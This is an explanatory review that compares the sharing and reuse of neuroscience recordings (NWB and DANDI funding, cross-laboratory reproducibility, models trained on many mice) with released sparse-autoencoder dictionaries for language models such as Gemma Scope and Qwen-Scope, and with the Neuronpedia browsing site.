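Funders provide another incentive. In their reply to the reviewers, Rübel and colleagues noted that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now requires the researchers it funds to share data in accepted formats and repositories, such as NWB and DANDI. A laboratory can meet this requirement by converting its files at the end of a project, so the rule may add data to the archive without changing researchers' daily work.

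### Who pays for the upkeep?

The Kavli Foundation, a private charity, paid for most of NWB's prototype. The NIH's BRAIN Initiative, a large programme to develop ways of studying the brain, began supporting the project a few months before the second version came out in early 2019. From 2021, its main grant provided more than $1 million a year. According to Neurodata Without Borders' *Grants and Projects*, that grant was for training and supporting researchers, extending NWB to new recording methods, maintaining the core software and building links with other tools.

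The grant ended on 28 February 2026. Shortly before, the team told The Transmitter that it had found no replacement. In a January 2026 version of its *Supporting NWB* page, the team warned that it would dissolve if it lost the money.

People could still open existing files without NWB's own software, because HDF5 is a general format, but they would have to work out for themselves how the contents are organized. Without maintenance, NWB could gradually become less usable, because PyNWB has to be updated as Python and the packages it depends on change, and new kinds of experiment need new types of data. Rübel, one of the two scientists who led the grant, compared NWB to a road network that would stay usable for a while after people stopped filling the potholes.

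NWB's licence lets anyone copy the code and take over its maintenance, but this would be a large job because the project has more than 750,000 lines of code in 23 repositories. Kilosort also depends on a few people, but a laboratory can keep using an old version if it likes the results. A data standard is harder to leave unchanged, because the archives, instruments and analysis programs that use it all keep changing. If each group made its own repairs, the versions could become so different that their files were no longer interchangeable.

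The BRAIN Initiative's budget had fallen in the years before the grant ended. Its money comes from a base allocation from ten NIH centres and payments under the 21st Century Cures Act. According to The Transmitter, Congress cut the base allocation by more than half in fiscal 2023. Later cuts to the Cures Act money reduced the NWB team's chances of winning other grants from the programme.

The budget then rose again, to $429 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *February 2026* bulletin. The bulletin puts the increase at $108 million, so the 2025 total was about $321 million. Base funding rose by only $4 million, and nearly all the rest of the increase came from the Cures Act, which provided $195 million.

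NWB's main grant would have taken up roughly 0.3% of the 2025 total. A larger budget makes a new grant easier to afford, but whether NWB gets one also depends on whether the programme's rules and reviewers favour maintenance. Rübel told The Transmitter that traditional science funding is not designed for maintenance. The grant that maintained the existing NWB software has ended, though smaller grants can still pay for some new software.

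Grant time limits add to the problem. NWB's main award is in the same grant category as NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* call for projects that spread new technologies. That call offers at most five years of funding, renewable once. The Allen Institute's first Observatory files in NWB format are already ten years old, and people may want to use them for much longer.

Archives have somewhat better funding prospects. NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative*, a proposal to continue the funding programme for data archives, describes eight archives that together hold nearly 14 petabytes. It presents continued support as a way to protect what the NIH has already invested. If the programme goes ahead but NWB finds no new support, the NIH could be paying to store NWB files while nobody is paid to maintain the format.

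Maryann Martone, who took part in NWB's early planning, told The Transmitter that nobody in the field had solved this problem and that the most durable projects draw on several funding sources. NWB's governance rules make its seven-member executive board responsible for organising sustainable funding, according to Neurodata Without Borders' *Team*.

The project was still active after the grant ended. It issued a newsletter in May 2026, listed in Neurodata Without Borders' *NeuroDataReHack 2025 Recordings Now Available* (2025) with a teaser about "leadership additions". It also extended its summer workshop on reusing data to seven days in July, according to Neurodata Without Borders' *NeuroDataReHack 2026*. A preview version of *Supporting NWB* from May no longer includes the warning about dissolution, with no reason given.

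These signs suggest that the team had not disbanded, but they do not show that it had replaced the grant. Its other funding could have paid for a newsletter and a workshop, and Janelia had hosted the previous year's event. The NIH call has application deadlines in June and October 2026, and it is unclear whether the NWB team has applied. As of early October 2026, we cannot tell from the public record whether anyone is paying for NWB's core maintenance.

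## How often are shared recordings reused, and can they be combined?

De Vries and colleagues reviewed the 111 papers and preprints listed on the CRCNS website to find out how much of the repository's data other researchers had used. These covered only 28 of its 150 datasets, and four of those 28 had more than ten uses each. The other 122 had no reuse on record.

The figures for DANDI are less detailed. Neurodata Without Borders gave its total of 231 reuse publications in an appeal for funding, without explaining how it counted them or how many used each dataset. If the total includes the 104 papers on the Allen surveys, they make up almost half of it. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a count for the whole archive.

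Even the number of shared datasets is uncertain. *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* (Iyer, Maxson Jones and colleagues) reports 640 public datasets on DANDI in June 2024, while Neurodata Without Borders reported over 450 in early 2026. The larger number probably includes brain scans and microscope images, which DANDI also accepts.

Users have also downloaded more than 2 petabytes of NWB data from DANDI, about five times what the archive holds in that format. But downloading one large recording ten times adds far more to this total than downloading one small file of spike times and publishing a paper from it.

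Uses of shared recordings vary. DANDI Archive's *Place Cells in Space* describes recordings from three rats that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1998. The recordings reached DANDI more than 25 years later, along with a notebook that calculates where on the track each neuron fired. The results closely match the original maps, so this reuse confirmed the earlier calculation but added no new finding.

Richard Burman, Paul Brodersen and colleagues at Oxford used DANDI data to test a result from their computer model of a neural circuit. They had found in their own mice that a common inhibitory receptor pulls a neuron's voltage towards about −64 millivolts when the mouse is awake and −81 under anaesthesia. In the model, a value close to the waking one made neurons fire less in step with one another and in more varied patterns. They then examined 662 neurons that Leslie Claar and colleagues at the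 Allen Institute had recorded in both states, and found the same two differences between waking and anaesthesia.

Their paper appeared in November 2023, five months after Claar's. According to DANDI Archive, the Allen and Oxford groups used different anaesthetics and worked in different layers of the cortex. The reanalysis therefore supports the Oxford group's idea but doesn't test it under the conditions of their own experiment.

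### Why a few datasets get most of the reuse

A survey with many stimuli and brain regions can often be reused for many more questions than a recording made to answer just one. The eight users whom de Vries and colleagues interviewed chose the Allen surveys for three main reasons. Some wanted an unusual feature, such as the number of regions recorded, some could not make that kind of recording themselves, and some wanted to check their own findings on independent data. One user, Marius Schneider, had looked at several open datasets and found the Allen probe survey the best documented.

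Documentation matters because a new dataset takes time to learn. General repositories such as Figshare and Zenodo accept data in any format for free, which makes depositing easy but leaves each user to work out how the files are organised. People who have already learned a dataset therefore have good reason to reuse it. Summer schools probably encourage this further by training students on the same few surveys.

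Developers of new methods have a further reason to use a dataset that others have used. Testing a program that estimates spikes from calcium imaging requires recordings in which the spikes are known, and few exist. Once one group has published a score on a set of recordings, the next group has to use the same set to show that its program is better, so it is useful for some reuse to be concentrated on a few datasets.

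It is more worrying if good datasets go unused because nobody can find them. De Vries and colleagues wanted a single index of all public recordings so that researchers could filter them by relevance and not overlook smaller studies.

### Uses that nobody counts

The CRCNS figures understate reuse. The calcium calibration dataset from Svoboda's laboratory, which is on CRCNS, has five tracked citations but has probably been used more than 100 times. The repository's list has only 111 publications and also covers 27 other datasets, so it has probably missed many papers. Some of the 122 datasets with no recorded reuse may have had users too.

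Citations of the article that first described the calibration data aren't a reliable measure of how often the data are reused. The article also introduced a calcium indicator that many laboratories use, so a citation may have nothing to do with the data.

Archives have different rules for credit, according to a review by Iyer and colleagues. DANDI asks users to cite the dataset's identifier. DABI, an archive that specialises in recordings from inside the human brain, requires users to cite the people who provided the data and acknowledge the archive's grant, and it tracks the resulting papers. BossDB, an archive for electron microscopy, had no specific citation rules at the time of the review.

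Poor tracking weakens the incentive to share. Preparing a dataset takes a laboratory time and mostly benefits other people. If a hiring or grant committee sees five citations for a dataset that has been used more than 100 times, the laboratory gets credit for less than a twentieth of that use. A researcher who expects this may reasonably spend the time on another paper.

De Vries and colleagues cite an astrophysics study that found that papers with links to their data receive more citations on average. This may encourage some researchers to share, but those who already do may differ from others in ways that attract citations. The US National Institutes of Health is sponsoring the S-index Challenge, a competition to develop a measure of how successfully scientists share data (The Transmitter's *Open neuroscience and data-sharing*). A measure based on tracked citations would undercount reuse,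 while one based on deposits would reward people even for uploading unusable files.

Funders' rules get even researchers who expect no credit to share their data. The BRAIN Initiative requires researchers to submit data to an archive every six months, though the data can stay private until the first related paper appears or the award ends, whichever comes first. But such rules give researchers little reason to make the files easy to understand.

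### Attempts to make reuse easier

Benjamin Dichter argues in The Transmitter (*Neuroscience’s open-data revolution is just getting started*) that comparatively few researchers use the available recordings. He thinks many don't know what exists or have technical trouble opening and analysing it. He also blames a culture that values new data over old, which leads people to assume that important work requires a new experiment.

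Dichter founded CatalystNeuro, a consulting company that, as he discloses, has a financial stake in the success of NWB and DANDI. Users of the Allen surveys reported technical difficulties similar to those he describes, so his account isn't the only evidence for them. His prediction that laboratories without open data will fall behind their competitors has less support, and his company would benefit if people believed it.

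His main remedy is training, so he started NeuroDataReHack, a free summer school where participants learn to use public recordings in their own projects. Another remedy is software that removes the first steps. Neurosift lets people look through DANDI's neurophysiology files in a web browser without writing code or installing anything, and Pynapple helps them load and analyse the data.

CatalystNeuro also built DANDI Atlas Explorer, a three-dimensional map of the mouse brain. Users can click on a region to see which datasets include recordings from it. The software reads brain region names from NWB files and matches them to a standard atlas. It covers 48 datasets, a small part of the archive, partly because it includes only mice. It presumably also leaves out datasets without region names it can match.

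Developers have also tried language models. *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* describes a chat assistant that helps users find, open and plot data, and a second tool that inspects a dataset and writes an introductory notebook for it with little human input. The developers ran the second tool on 12 recent datasets. Specialists in neurophysiology data found the notebooks generally accurate and rated most of them "very helpful".

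Specialists can spot errors in a notebook, but they are poor judges of whether a beginner could follow it. A better test would give newcomers an unfamiliar dataset, some with the notebook and some without, and compare how many in each group completed a correct analysis. There is little evidence so far that any of these tools has increased the number of papers that reuse data.

### Do recordings from different laboratories agree?

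Recordings are hard to combine, even when well documented, if the results depend on which laboratory made them. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) tested whether they do by having ten laboratories repeat the same experiment. Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*.

Each laboratory aimed a Neuropixels probe at the same point in the mouse brain, so that it passed through the visual cortex, two parts of the hippocampus and two parts of the thalamus. During each recording, the mouse turned a wheel to show on which side of a screen a grating had appeared. The laboratories used the same equipment, surgery, training and data processing, and made 121 recordings.

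Banga and colleagues called a result reproducible if an analyst could not tell from the data which laboratory had produced it. They tested this by comparing the differences between laboratories with those that appeared when they randomly shuffled the laboratory labels.

They first had to discard about a third of the recordings:

| Reason | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Equipment failed during the experiment | 10 |
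| No images of the brain afterwards to locate the probe | 8 |
| Too many noisy channels | 10 |
| Other faults in the recording, such as drift | 6 |
| The mouse completed fewer than 400 trials | 5 |
| **Kept for analysis** | **82** |

Many of the discarded recordings were clear outliers, and Banga and colleagues concluded that quality control improved reproducibility. They published ten of their criteria, with code, for other laboratories to use. One requires at least one good neuron for every ten recording sites in each brain region. Others reject single units with very small spikes or signs of contamination. Someone who combined public recordings without such checks might mistake a noisy probe for a difference between laboratories.

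On average, the probes entered the brain 356 micrometres from the planned point and at an angle 7.5 degrees from the planned one, and some missed their thalamic targets. No laboratory was significantly worse than the others. The team could correct for these errors because they had imaged each brain and traced the probe's path. For combining recordings, these traced positions are more reliable than the planned coordinates, which may place a neuron in the wrong region.

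The basic properties of the recordings agreed well between laboratories. The team compared five properties, including firing rates, spike sizes and the number of neurons found, in each of the five regions. Of these 25 comparisons, only spike size in the visual cortex differed significantly between laboratories. A classifier trained on the five properties could identify the brain region but not the laboratory.

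The neurons' responses during the task were less consistent between laboratories. The share of neurons that responded to a given event differed significantly in only one case, again in the visual cortex. But in the thalamus, the strength of the responses differed between laboratories in some of the tests. In recordings from the University of California, Los Angeles, neurons in one thalamic region showed no average change in firing when the mice began to move, while recordings from the Champalimaud centre in Lisbon showed a large, consistent change. The team checked the animals' behaviour and the positions of the neurons but could not find a simple explanation.

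The laboratories' results agreed better when the team considered each neuron's responses as a whole. They used a regression model to describe each neuron with 32 numbers that captured how its activity related to the stimulus, the mouse's movements, its choice and the outcome. A classifier given these numbers identified the neuron's region better than chance, scoring 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. When identifying the laboratory, it scored 0.14, which was not significantly better than chance. A finding that depends on one statistical test of single neurons is thus less likely to hold in another laboratory than one based on the neurons' full responses.

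These laboratories had worked hard to use the same methods. Banga and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on the agreement to expect from published studies, where methods usually differ. Two arbitrary recordings on DANDI may well agree less.

Shared raw data can remove some of the differences, however. Banga and colleagues also compared their recordings with probe data from Steinmetz and the Allen Institute. Because different sorters find different numbers of neurons, they first re-sorted all the recordings with the IBL's software. After applying the same quality checks, they found no significant difference in the number of neurons per recording site within a given type of brain region. The comparison would not have been fair if the other groups had released only their spike times.

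### Training one model on many mice

The IBL used the same task and methods to map activity across the mouse brain, a much larger project that it published in *Nature* in 2025. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset contains over 600 hours of recordings from 139 mice and 276 brain regions. The laboratories inserted probes 688 times and found more than 600,000 units before quality filtering. *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution*, which uses 354 sessions from the project, gives the number of laboratories as 12.

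Such a collection lets researchers test whether recordings from many animals are more useful combined than separate. They can train a model on most of the mice, adapt it to a new mouse, and compare it with a model trained only on the new mouse. If the first model predicts better, it must have learned something from the other mice that also applies to the new one.

Recordings from different mice are hard to combine because no neuron appears in two mice, so a model cannot assume that unit 17 in one recording corresponds to unit 17 in another. POYO, introduced in 2023, treats each spike as a separate item, much as a language model treats a word fragment. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) explains that this lets a single model train on recordings from different sessions, animals and tasks. The model still has to learn a description of each unit in a new recording, but it can keep most of what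 it learned before.

Andre and colleagues trained several models of this kind on 126 of the IBL mice and tested them on the other 13. In each test session, they used the first 40% of trials to adapt the model, the next 20% to check its settings and the last 40% to score it. They compared these with seven single-session models whose settings they had tuned extensively.

The table compares POYO+, a later version of POYO, with the best single-session model for each task. In the first five rows, a score of 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The last three rows give the share of correct answers, calculated separately for each possible answer and then averaged.

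| What the model predicted | Best single-session model | POYO+, trained on many mice |
|---|---|---|
| Licking | 0.559 | 0.678 |
| Whisker movement | 0.389 | 0.380 |
| Wheel speed | 0.330 | 0.362 |
| Right paw speed | 0.225 | 0.249 |
| Left paw speed | 0.194 | 0.200 |
| Reward | 0.887 | 0.898 |
| Left or right choice | 0.644 | 0.689 |
| Contrast of the grating | 0.224 | 0.267 |

POYO+ did better than the single-session models on seven of the eight tasks, even though the comparison could use a different single-session model for each task. Most of the gains are modest. For the mouse's choice, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.9% (chance is 50%). POYO+ also learned all eight tasks together, so its advantage may come partly from combining tasks and partly from the additional mice.

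Adapting a model already trained on many mice also took substantially less computing than tuning a new model for every session.

In the second set of tests, models had to predict neural activity. When Andre and colleagues trained the models on the start of a session and tested them on the end, they could barely distinguish the models. They suspect that a unit may not correspond to the same neuron for that long, the problem that drift causes for spike sorters. They therefore alternated five-minute blocks of training and test data.

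On these tests, two models pretrained on many mice each did best at one task. MtM was best at filling in the activity of hidden neurons, scoring 0.191 compared with 0.176 for the best single-session model. NDT-Stitch was best at predicting the next 200 milliseconds, scoring 0.177 compared with 0.158. On each task, the other pretrained model lost to at least one single-session model, so Andre and colleagues' statement that pretrained models beat single-session ones on every measure holds only for the better of the two.

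The third test was to identify which of ten broad brain regions a unit came from, in mice whose region labels the models had never seen. NuCLR, a model designed to learn stable properties of individual neurons, scored up to 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 without adaptation to the new mice. POYO+ scored at most 0.132, well below the 0.263 to 0.519 achieved with simple statistics on the intervals between a unit's spikes. Training POYO+ on many mice to predict behaviour evidently gave it very little information about where neurons were.

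Combining shared recordings therefore helps, but the benefit depends on what the model learns to predict. Andre and colleagues note that all their data come from one species, one type of probe and one task, and that the exact ranking of similar models changes with the choice of test mice. They did not test NEDS, another recent model, which was trained to predict both behaviour from neural activity and neural activity from behaviour. They consider it an open question whether larger collections will keep improving predictions, as they have for language models.

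Other groups have moved models between experiments that were not designed to match. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) introduces Spikachu, a low-energy model for decoding movement, and adapts a version trained on many sessions to recordings from a new animal, with a new task and different equipment. The adapted model scored 0.56 on one such dataset and 0.78 on another, where 1 would be perfect.

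Researchers are also combining calcium imaging recordings. In *CalM*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings from many mice and sessions. They describe its predictions of future activity as competitive with those of strong specialised models.

*CAPT* (2026) trained a model on just one mouse dataset. After adaptation, the model outperformed rivals on recordings from other mice, zebrafish larvae and the worm *C. elegans*. The paper says that the reasons for this transfer between species are only partly understood. Such wide transfer from a single dataset also complicates the case for pooling. Measuring what a variety of laboratories adds would require comparing a model trained on mice from one laboratory with a model trained on the same number of mice from several.

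Better predictions may also be of limited use to neuroscientists. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) notes that developers built most of these models to decode behaviour or classify diagnoses, and that the field lacks scientifically meaningful tests for them. A model that predicts a mouse's choices slightly more accurately has learned something that many mouse brains share, but researchers still have to work out what it is.

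## What is in a released sparse-autoencoder dictionary, and what is it comparable to?

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to turn a language model's activations into short lists of features. Training one for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so a few groups have trained full sets and released them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves as

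f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and x̂ is the rebuilt version. f(x) is a list of M feature strengths, where M is much larger than n. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are fixed offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results.

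The function σ applies a threshold. It keeps a strength that is above the feature's threshold θ and sets any other strength to zero:

σ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and thresholds to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, a constant the researchers choose. A larger λ produces fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

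Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the dictionary's directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder gives them strengths of 3 and 1. A threshold of 1.5 removes the second feature, while a threshold of 0.5 keeps both. A different dictionary might contain the direction (0.95, 0.32), which at a strength of 3.17 nearly reproduces the activation by itself.

| Directions | Threshold | Active features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Loss |
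|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 + λ |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | (3, 1) | 0 | 2λ |
| (0.95, 0.32) | 1.5 | 1 | (3.01, 1.01) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 + λ |

With the first dictionary, the loss is lower with two features if λ is below 1 and with one feature if λ is above 1. The second dictionary gives a lower loss than either option for almost any λ.

The second dictionary's list is shorter, but it may be harder to interpret correctly. If the first number in the activation rose for French text and the second for quotations, the first dictionary could report these separately, while the second dictionary would report a single feature for French quotations. If the two properties often occurred together in the training text, the combined feature would give a lower loss, even if the model used the two separately. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues,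 2025) lists as an open question whether real dictionaries contain false combinations of this kind.

The thresholds are hard to train because standard training methods need gradual changes to follow. A small change to a threshold usually leaves the number of active features the same, but sometimes it abruptly switches a feature on or off. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used a smoothed estimate of the effect of moving each threshold. Early dictionaries for language models limited the number of active features by penalizing their total strength rather than their number. A Top-k dictionary keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, such as the 50 strongest, however simple or complicated the text is.

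Researchers can attach a sparse autoencoder at several points in a model. In each layer, attention moves information between fragments of the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each fragment separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer.

A transcoder is a similar network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, instead of reconstructing the input. With a transcoder for each layer, researchers can trace how features in earlier layers contribute to features in later ones.

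### What the large releases contain

A released dictionary is mostly two tables of numbers, the encoder and the decoder. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set from Alibaba's Qwen team, each dictionary for the model Qwen3.5-2B has 32,768 features, and each activation has 2,048 numbers, so each table contains about 67 million weights. The set has two dictionaries for each of the model's 24 layers. Together they contain about 6.4 billion weights, roughly three times as many as the model itself.

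Gemma Scope was one of the first large sets. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in July 2024 for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the high cost of training such sets had limited research outside industry, and that several earlier large dictionaries were hard to build on because they were for proprietary models.

The table compares Gemma Scope with the two most comprehensive later sets. In model names, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

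| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Qwen-Scope (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and part of 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, each in a base and a chat version | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7B to 35B |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B | All | All |
| Points in each layer | Attention, MLP and residual stream | The same three, plus transcoders | Residual stream only |
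| Features per dictionary | 16,384 to about 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Stated cost | Over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3; about 20 pebibytes stored | About 110 petabytes stored | – |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | Qwen's own |

Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 if versions with different numbers of active features are counted separately. They contain more than 30 million features, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many to overlap. The amount of computation used is striking when compared with GPT-3's, because GPT-3 was OpenAI's largest model in 2020 and the models Gemma Scope describes are fairly small.

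Storing activations was a large part of the work. For the 9B model, the activations from one point in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes, more than all the raw voltage recordings in the Allen Institute's Neuropixels survey. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations instead of regenerating them for each dictionary because they calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost no more than a tenth as much as generating them once more.

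The main gap in the first release, Gemma Scope, was its coverage of chat models, which are base models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It covered only three layers of one chat model, and it had transcoders only for the 2B base model.

The other large set of 2024 was Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. It covers a single base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and includes transcoders in two sizes, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later released dictionaries for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

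Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab that it knew of. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for the chat models by taking the finished dictionaries for the base models and training them a little further on chat responses. This makes it easier to compare a feature before and after a model's chat training than if the two dictionaries had been trained independently.

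The set also has dictionaries that span several layers. A property such as "this text is in French" may persist through much of a model, and separate dictionaries would each have to learn it again, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Each feature in a crosscoder can describe activations in several layers at once. Gemma Scope 2 provides crosscoders for four layers of every model. It provides cross-layer transcoders, which do the same for MLP outputs, only for the two smallest model sizes. The number of weights in such a network grows roughly with the square of the number of layers it covers.

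To help users choose among the many versions, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream dictionaries with about 262,000 features for studying a particular behaviour, and transcoders for tracing the steps that lead to an output. It also says that the team has made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but hopes others will find the tools useful.

Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba Cloud dates to April 2026, contains 544 dictionaries in 14 groups. It has no transcoders and no dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs. Only one of the seven models it covers is a chat model. The Qwen team trained the dictionaries on text from its private collection, and its account of the training does not give the amount of text or computing used.

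Smaller releases sometimes have the same gap in their records. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares public dictionaries for Pythia, a family of small research models. Two of the releases report training on 8.2 billion fragments of text, but a third gives no figure. If the third performed worse, a user could not tell whether the method was at fault or the developers had stopped training too soon.

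### Browsing features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look at features without downloading a dictionary or owning a graphics card. A feature's page shows the passages of text that activate it most strongly, how often it is active, and which next words it makes the model more likely to predict. On many pages, visitors can also type their own text to see whether it activates the feature.

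They can also strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes, which researchers call steering. To do this, software adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αd.

Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α suppresses the feature.

The Qwen team used steering to correct a model that had switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the features by their activity during the faulty answer and found that feature 6159, which is associated with Chinese, was highly active. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. This example shows how someone might use a released dictionary to find and correct a fault, but the team chose it as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often the method works.

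Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Visitors played a game in which they wrote more than 10,000 descriptions of neurons, and half scored higher than descriptions by GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. In early 2024, Lin closed the game because it served only one research question, and began to host other researchers' work instead.

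In March 2025, Neuronpedia had data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and similar items. It now lists 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. The data include the Google, Fudan, Goodfire and Qwen sets, as well as dictionaries that individual researchers trained for newer models such as Gemma 4 and Olmo 3. The site does not offer every tool for every set. On its *Qwen Scope* page, for example, visitors can browse features of one small model but cannot test them on their own text.

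Before 2025, Lin's small team had to do most of the engineering for each new release, which limited how many it could take on. He made the site's code public partly so researchers could add their own tools or run their own copies. The site's backers include several charitable funders and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

### How a feature gets its description

Each feature in a trained dictionary has a number and a direction but no description. Nobody could read through the examples for 30 million features, so researchers have language models write the descriptions.

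The usual way to describe a feature is to give a capable language model passages that strongly activate it and ask what they have in common. If the passages are all recipes, the model might write "cooking instructions". EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published an open-source program that does this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the program and five new ways to score the descriptions.

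To write and test the feature descriptions for Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues first gave a language model some passages that activated a feature and some that did not, and asked it to describe the feature. They then gave a model the description and another set of passages in random order, and asked which ones would activate the feature. The description scored higher the more passages the model sorted correctly. Features that were active less often tended to score slightly higher.

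A description can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a feature responds only to French legal documents but is described as "text in French". If all the other passages in the test are in English, the model will sort every passage correctly. The test would reveal the mistake only if it included other French text, such as novels or recipes. A description based only on the strongest examples may also be inaccurate for the many passages that activate the feature weakly.

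A high score is also not good evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores do not distinguish trained models from models with random parameters. Someone who searches Neuronpedia for "deception" and finds a matching description should therefore treat it as a suggestion to check. The description is an interpretation of the dictionary, which is itself an interpretation of the model, and either may contain errors.

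### What outsiders have done with the releases

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined public transcoders from four sources, including Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, for 11 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning they largely reproduce single neurons in the model's own MLPs. This matters because researchers train transcoders to find something easier to interpret than those neurons. The paper also includes some transcoders trained for the study, but few groups could afford to train full sets for 11 models, and a result from only one set might have reflected one team's choices.

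That study also shows why licences matter. Three of its four sources had standard licences that allowed reuse, but the researchers used the cross-layer transcoders from the fourth with the author's permission. Asking permission was a small obstacle for one study, but it would be impractical for a tool that automatically loads hundreds of dictionaries.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to examine what changes inside a model when developers train it further on example answers. McDougall and colleagues had listed this as a question they hoped others would study. The release suits this work well because every dictionary for a base model has a counterpart for the chat version.

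For small models, researchers can often train their own dictionaries instead of using a released set. The Pythia study trained eight for a model with 70 million parameters, using about 200 million activations for each. Gemma Scope used between 4 and 16 billion fragments of text per dictionary, on models at least 28 times as large. Released sets are therefore most useful for models that are large enough to do interesting things but too large for most groups to train dictionaries on themselves.

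Outsiders can also use the sets to check claims about methods. According to the survey, published comparisons of transcoders and sparse autoencoders differ on which gives the better balance of accuracy and sparsity. In Gemma Scope, transcoders did worse at all six layers that Lieberum and colleagues compared. Both kinds of network are now public for every layer of Gemma 3, so other groups can repeat the comparison on the same models.

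Nobody appears to have counted the studies that use these dictionaries, as de Vries and colleagues did for the Allen surveys. Download figures offer little help, because the main Hugging Face page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* does not track downloads and the dictionaries themselves are on other pages. The dictionaries do appear to be used in teaching. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, built course material on the first Gemma Scope and planned to move it to the second. Summer schools similarly train neuroscience students on the Allen surveys.

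### What corresponds to what

The neuroscience resources and their closest counterparts in interpretability are roughly these:

| Neuroscience | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| A mouse's brain | An open-weight model |
| Images shown to the mouse | Text given to the model |
| Raw voltages or films | Activations |
| Kilosort and other spike sorters | Programs that train sparse autoencoders |
| Sorted units | The features of a dictionary |
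| The Allen website with plots for every cell | Neuronpedia |
| Neurodata Without Borders | Conventions for storing and loading dictionaries |
| Recordings with ground truth | Benchmarks for dictionaries |

A released dictionary has more in common with sorted units than with a survey dataset. It is the output of one method, and it depends on the number of features, the value of λ, the point in the layer and the training text that its developers chose. Two groups can train quite different dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, just as two spike sorters can extract different units from the same voltages. A user who downloads a dictionary has to accept all of its developers' choices.

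A spike sorter makes an error if it divides one neuron's spikes between two units, because there was only one cell. By contrast, a larger sparse-autoencoder dictionary often splits a broad feature from a smaller dictionary into several narrower ones, so "French" might become "French news" and "French recipes". This may be a useful refinement, and without an independent list of the model's features, nobody can say how many there should have been.

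Unlike a list of spike times, a dictionary can also be used to study responses to new inputs. Users of the Allen surveys are limited to the images and films that the mice saw, but a researcher with a dictionary and its model can run both on any text. If a feature responds to a story, she can scramble the sentences and find out within seconds whether it still responds.

Every laboratory can work on an exact copy of the same model. The Qwen team's feature 6159 has the same direction for everyone who downloads that dictionary, whereas a unit from one mouse has no exact counterpart in another. According to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*, the site gives each dictionary an identifier made up of the model, the layer, a short description and the author's name. If a paper includes this identifier and the feature's number, any reader can look up the feature.

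This consistency has limits, since a dictionary fits only one model and usually only one layer. When a company releases a new model, somebody has to train a new set of dictionaries. A neuroscientist also has to sort each new recording, but the same version of Kilosort can do it with few resources.

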